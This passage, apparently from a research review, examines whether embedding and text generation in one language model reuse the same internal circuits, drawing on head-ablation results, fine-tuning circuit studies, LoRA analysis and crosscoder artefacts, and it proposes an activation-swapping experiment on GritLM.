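The team then replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages. Each group in the table contains the 20 heads with the largest effects at one kind of position. The score for judging is F1, and guessing gets about 0.5. Reranking starts from a BM25 ranking that scores 0.51.

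| Heads replaced | Judging relevance | Reranking |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 20 at the document | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 at the query | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 20 at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 20 at the last position | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| all four groups | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Fewer than a tenth of the model's 1,024 heads are necessary for both judging and reranking. The same layers also tended to matter for prompts about one document and prompts comparing two. This is good evidence that related generation tasks reuse the same parts of the model.

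This evidence is weaker for embeddings. Removing the last-position heads does the most damage, and at least one of them seems mainly to write "yes" or "no", which an embedding doesn't need. In a pilot test where the model answered "document A" or "document B", the early layers behaved much as they did with yes-or-no answers, and the clear differences were in the late layers, at the last position. If producing an embedding is like using another answer format, it might use the same early heads and different late ones. Replacing the document heads did little damage, perhaps because other heads hold the same information, so removal alone could miss components that the two uses share.

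Overlap counts can also mislead. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) compares two ways of finding the heads that locate relevant text in a long prompt. In the same Llama model, removing 32 heads found by the newer method made the model fail almost completely at finding a planted fact, while removing 32 found by the older method did much less harm. The two lists share 8 heads, whereas two random lists of 32 would share one on average. An overlap can therefore be eight times what chance predicts even when most of the function depends on heads outside it.

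### What fine-tuning does to existing circuits

Several studies of generators suggest that fine-tuning mostly adapts mechanisms the model already has. According to Li and colleagues' summary of this work, Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning preserved and strengthened an existing mechanism for entity tracking, or keeping track of facts about the things a text mentions. Jain and colleagues (2024) trained models on artificial tasks, examined them with pruning and probes, and described fine-tuning as a thin wrapper around abilities from pretraining. On that account, a model can appear to lose an ability it still has.

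Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that such studies often use tasks the model could already do. They fine-tuned three generators, with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters, on five kinds of maths problem that the models initially handled badly. This is closer to training a generator for embedding, since generators are poor at search before fine-tuning, even if they already have much of the information.

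They treated the model as a graph, with heads and feed-forward networks as nodes and the signals between them as edges. At each of several points in training, they kept the 5% of edges that most affected the answer. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, these edges reproduced over 80% of the full model's performance on most tasks. They then measured how much the circuit changed between $n$ successive pairs of checkpoints:

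$$\text{change rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \frac{\text{nodes or edges that changed from } t \text{ to } t+1}{\text{number in the first circuit}}$$

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Fine-tuning therefore seemed to connect mostly the same components in new ways.

Nodes may look more stable than edges partly because of how they are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so nodes would look more stable even if the edges changed at random. For example, if a head has three edges and each independently drops out 30% of the time, the head drops out less than 3% of the time.

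If the finding holds, it is consistent with using a small switch, such as soft tokens, to move between embedding and generation. Soft tokens can't change any weights, but they can change which positions a head attends to and what later components receive. They could therefore alter the edges of a circuit without changing the heads themselves.

However, in Li and colleagues' fine-tuned generators, a large overlap between the components that matter for two tasks did not guarantee that training on one would help the other, and sometimes the other got worse. Heavy sharing between embedding and generation could similarly mean more interference. GritLM's embedding-only control lost its ability to generate, possibly because the contrastive loss altered components that both uses need, but a change confined to the last few layers could have had the same effect.

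### Changed weights are a poor guide

The switch between embedding and generation may not be confined to the weights that training changed. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) provides an example of how a change can spread. It used adapters that change only the matrices that compute attention's queries, keys and values, then intervened on the output of each attention or feed-forward block. The feed-forward blocks accounted for 58% of the measured shift in predictions and attention for 42%. The feed-forward networks were frozen, but the adapters had changed their inputs, and the networks passed the effect on.

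The direction of a weight change doesn't identify a circuit either. For a linear layer, the gradient is a sum over tokens,

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_t \delta_t\, a_t^\top$$

where $a_t$ is the layer's input and $\delta_t$ is the error signal that comes back from the loss. At the start of training, the inputs are the same for any loss applied to the same texts. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, trained copies of a small Pythia model on plain text, on instructions and on preferences between answers. In all three, the updates to the query and key matrices were concentrated in the main directions of the layer's input, at 3.5 to 6.9 times the level expected by chance.

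If the texts and mask stayed the same, a contrastive loss would start from the same inputs as the generation loss. Training for embedding and training for generation could therefore change similar directions in the weights even if the two tasks don't use the same circuit.

### Looking for features that only one use has

Crosscoders compare two models through their activations. They extend the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each item, or feature, corresponds to a recognizable concept. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for a model before and after tuning. For a text $x$, it computes one set of feature strengths $f_j(x)$ and reconstructs both hidden states from them:

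$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Each feature has a separate vector $d_j$ for each model. If its vector is long in the chat model and has zero length in the base model, the natural conclusion is that tuning created the feature.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this conclusion is often wrong. The usual training penalizes the length of the vectors to keep few features active, which can erase a feature from the model where it is weak. Suppose a feature always has strength 1 and a true length of $a$, and training minimizes $(a-d)^2 + 2d$ over lengths $d \ge 0$. The best $d$ is $a - 1$, or zero if $a$ is below 1. A feature with length 5 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base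 model would get lengths of 4 and 0, so it would look new in the chat model even though both models have it.

The other artefact arises when the dictionary describes the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a different combination of features in the base model. Minder and colleagues detected both problems by testing how well each feature that looked exclusive to the chat model explained the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 such features failed the test. A different training rule, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch and doesn't penalize length directly, largely solved the problem. The features that remained exclusive included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

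The same method could compare GritLM's two modes. The two bias vectors $b$ would absorb any constant shift between them, so the dictionary would only need to capture differences that vary with the text. The correction would matter because a concept could easily be present in both modes but weaker in one.

Researchers have mostly applied sparse autoencoders to finished embeddings. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) uses them to explain search results, and *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) does the same for medical search, adding a contrastive loss to keep the sparse vectors useful for retrieval. The autoencoders' features show what an embedding contains, but not which attention heads put it there.

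### Whether the results carry over to embedding

If embedding reuses the generator's circuits, a small switch should be enough to change between the two uses, as it is in PromptEmbedder. Inferring shared circuits from the success of a small switch is less reliable, because task vectors show that a small input can select among abilities a model already has, and those abilities need not share a circuit.

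The fine-tuning studies also cover a smaller change than the switch from generating to embedding. A model fine-tuned for entity tracking or maths still produces tokens through the unembedding matrix, so the heads that write its answer remain useful. Contrastive training changes the loss, the readout and often the attention mask, so only some heads might keep their function.

The case for reuse is strongest for the early work of identifying words, resolving what they refer to and combining them into phrases. Both uses need this work, so contrastive training probably leaves it mostly intact. The case is weakest for the heads that produce the next token and those that combine a whole text into one vector. Lei and colleagues' pruning results are consistent with this division but don't test it.

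### Swapping activations between modes

A direct test would need a model that embeds and generates with the same weights. The causal version of GritLM from Muennighoff and colleagues' early tests would suit it better than the final model, because the final model changes its attention mask between embedding and generation, which would affect every result. The test could use pairs of texts that differ in one word, such as "The clinic treats dogs" and "The clinic treats cats".

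For generation, the prompt would ask which animals the clinic treats, and the measure $m$ would be the score of "dogs" minus the score of "cats". For embedding, $m$ would be the text's cosine with a fixed document about dogs minus its cosine with one about cats. The experiment would run as follows:

1. In each mode, run the "cats" text and replace one head's outputs at the text's positions with those from the "dogs" run in the same mode. Calculate

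$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{cats}}}{m_{\text{dogs}} - m_{\text{cats}}}$$

This gives each head one score for embedding and another for generation.
2. Run the "cats" text in generation mode and insert the head's outputs from the "dogs" run in *embedding* mode. Then do the reverse. If the two modes represent the animal in the same way, $R$ should be about as high as in step 1.
3. Repeat the swap after removing the average difference between modes. For each head, subtract its average output in the source mode and add its average output in the destination mode, computing both averages over unrelated texts.

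The third step separates a constant shift from a change in how the head represents content. Single heads may have small effects, so the swaps should also cover groups of heads, whole attention blocks and feed-forward blocks.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The same heads matter in both modes, and swaps work unadjusted | The embedding draws on what the generator already computes |
| The same heads matter, but swaps work only after the adjustment | A shared circuit with a simple switch |
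| Different heads matter, and swaps fail even after the adjustment | Separate modes that share weights but little computation |
| Swaps work in early layers and fail in later ones | A shared trunk with separate endings |

GritLM's reuse of stored documents was already a crude version of step 2, but it moved every key and value at once, so it couldn't isolate the effect of individual heads.

The test would have to change for the view that one causal pass can yield both an embedding and an answer. In ULME, swapping states at the question's positions would do nothing, because those states are identical in both uses. Researchers could instead replace one attention head's outputs at those positions with their averages and measure the damage to the slot's embedding and to the answer. When measuring the answer, they would need to block attention to the slots so that damage to a slot can't spread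 to it. The two outputs would draw on one computation if the same heads mattered for both, but would be largely separate if different heads mattered, even though the single pass would still be efficient.

The swaps need controls. Inserting the "cats" outputs from the other mode would measure how much a swap disrupts the model when the content stays the same. Comparing two differently worded generation prompts would show how much agreement to expect within one use. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) calls for placebo controls to separate the effect of a particular kind of training from general drift. Here the placebo would be a copy of the same base model trained for as many steps on generation alone. If its heads changed their roles as much as the joint model's did, the contrastive loss would not be the cause.

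Most of the tools for this exist. *MechIR* (2025) extends TransformerLens, a standard library for patching generators, to retrieval models. The texts would need to differ in topic, date and negation as well as in subject (cats or dogs), because a circuit that carries the subject of a sentence to both outputs may not carry the other information.
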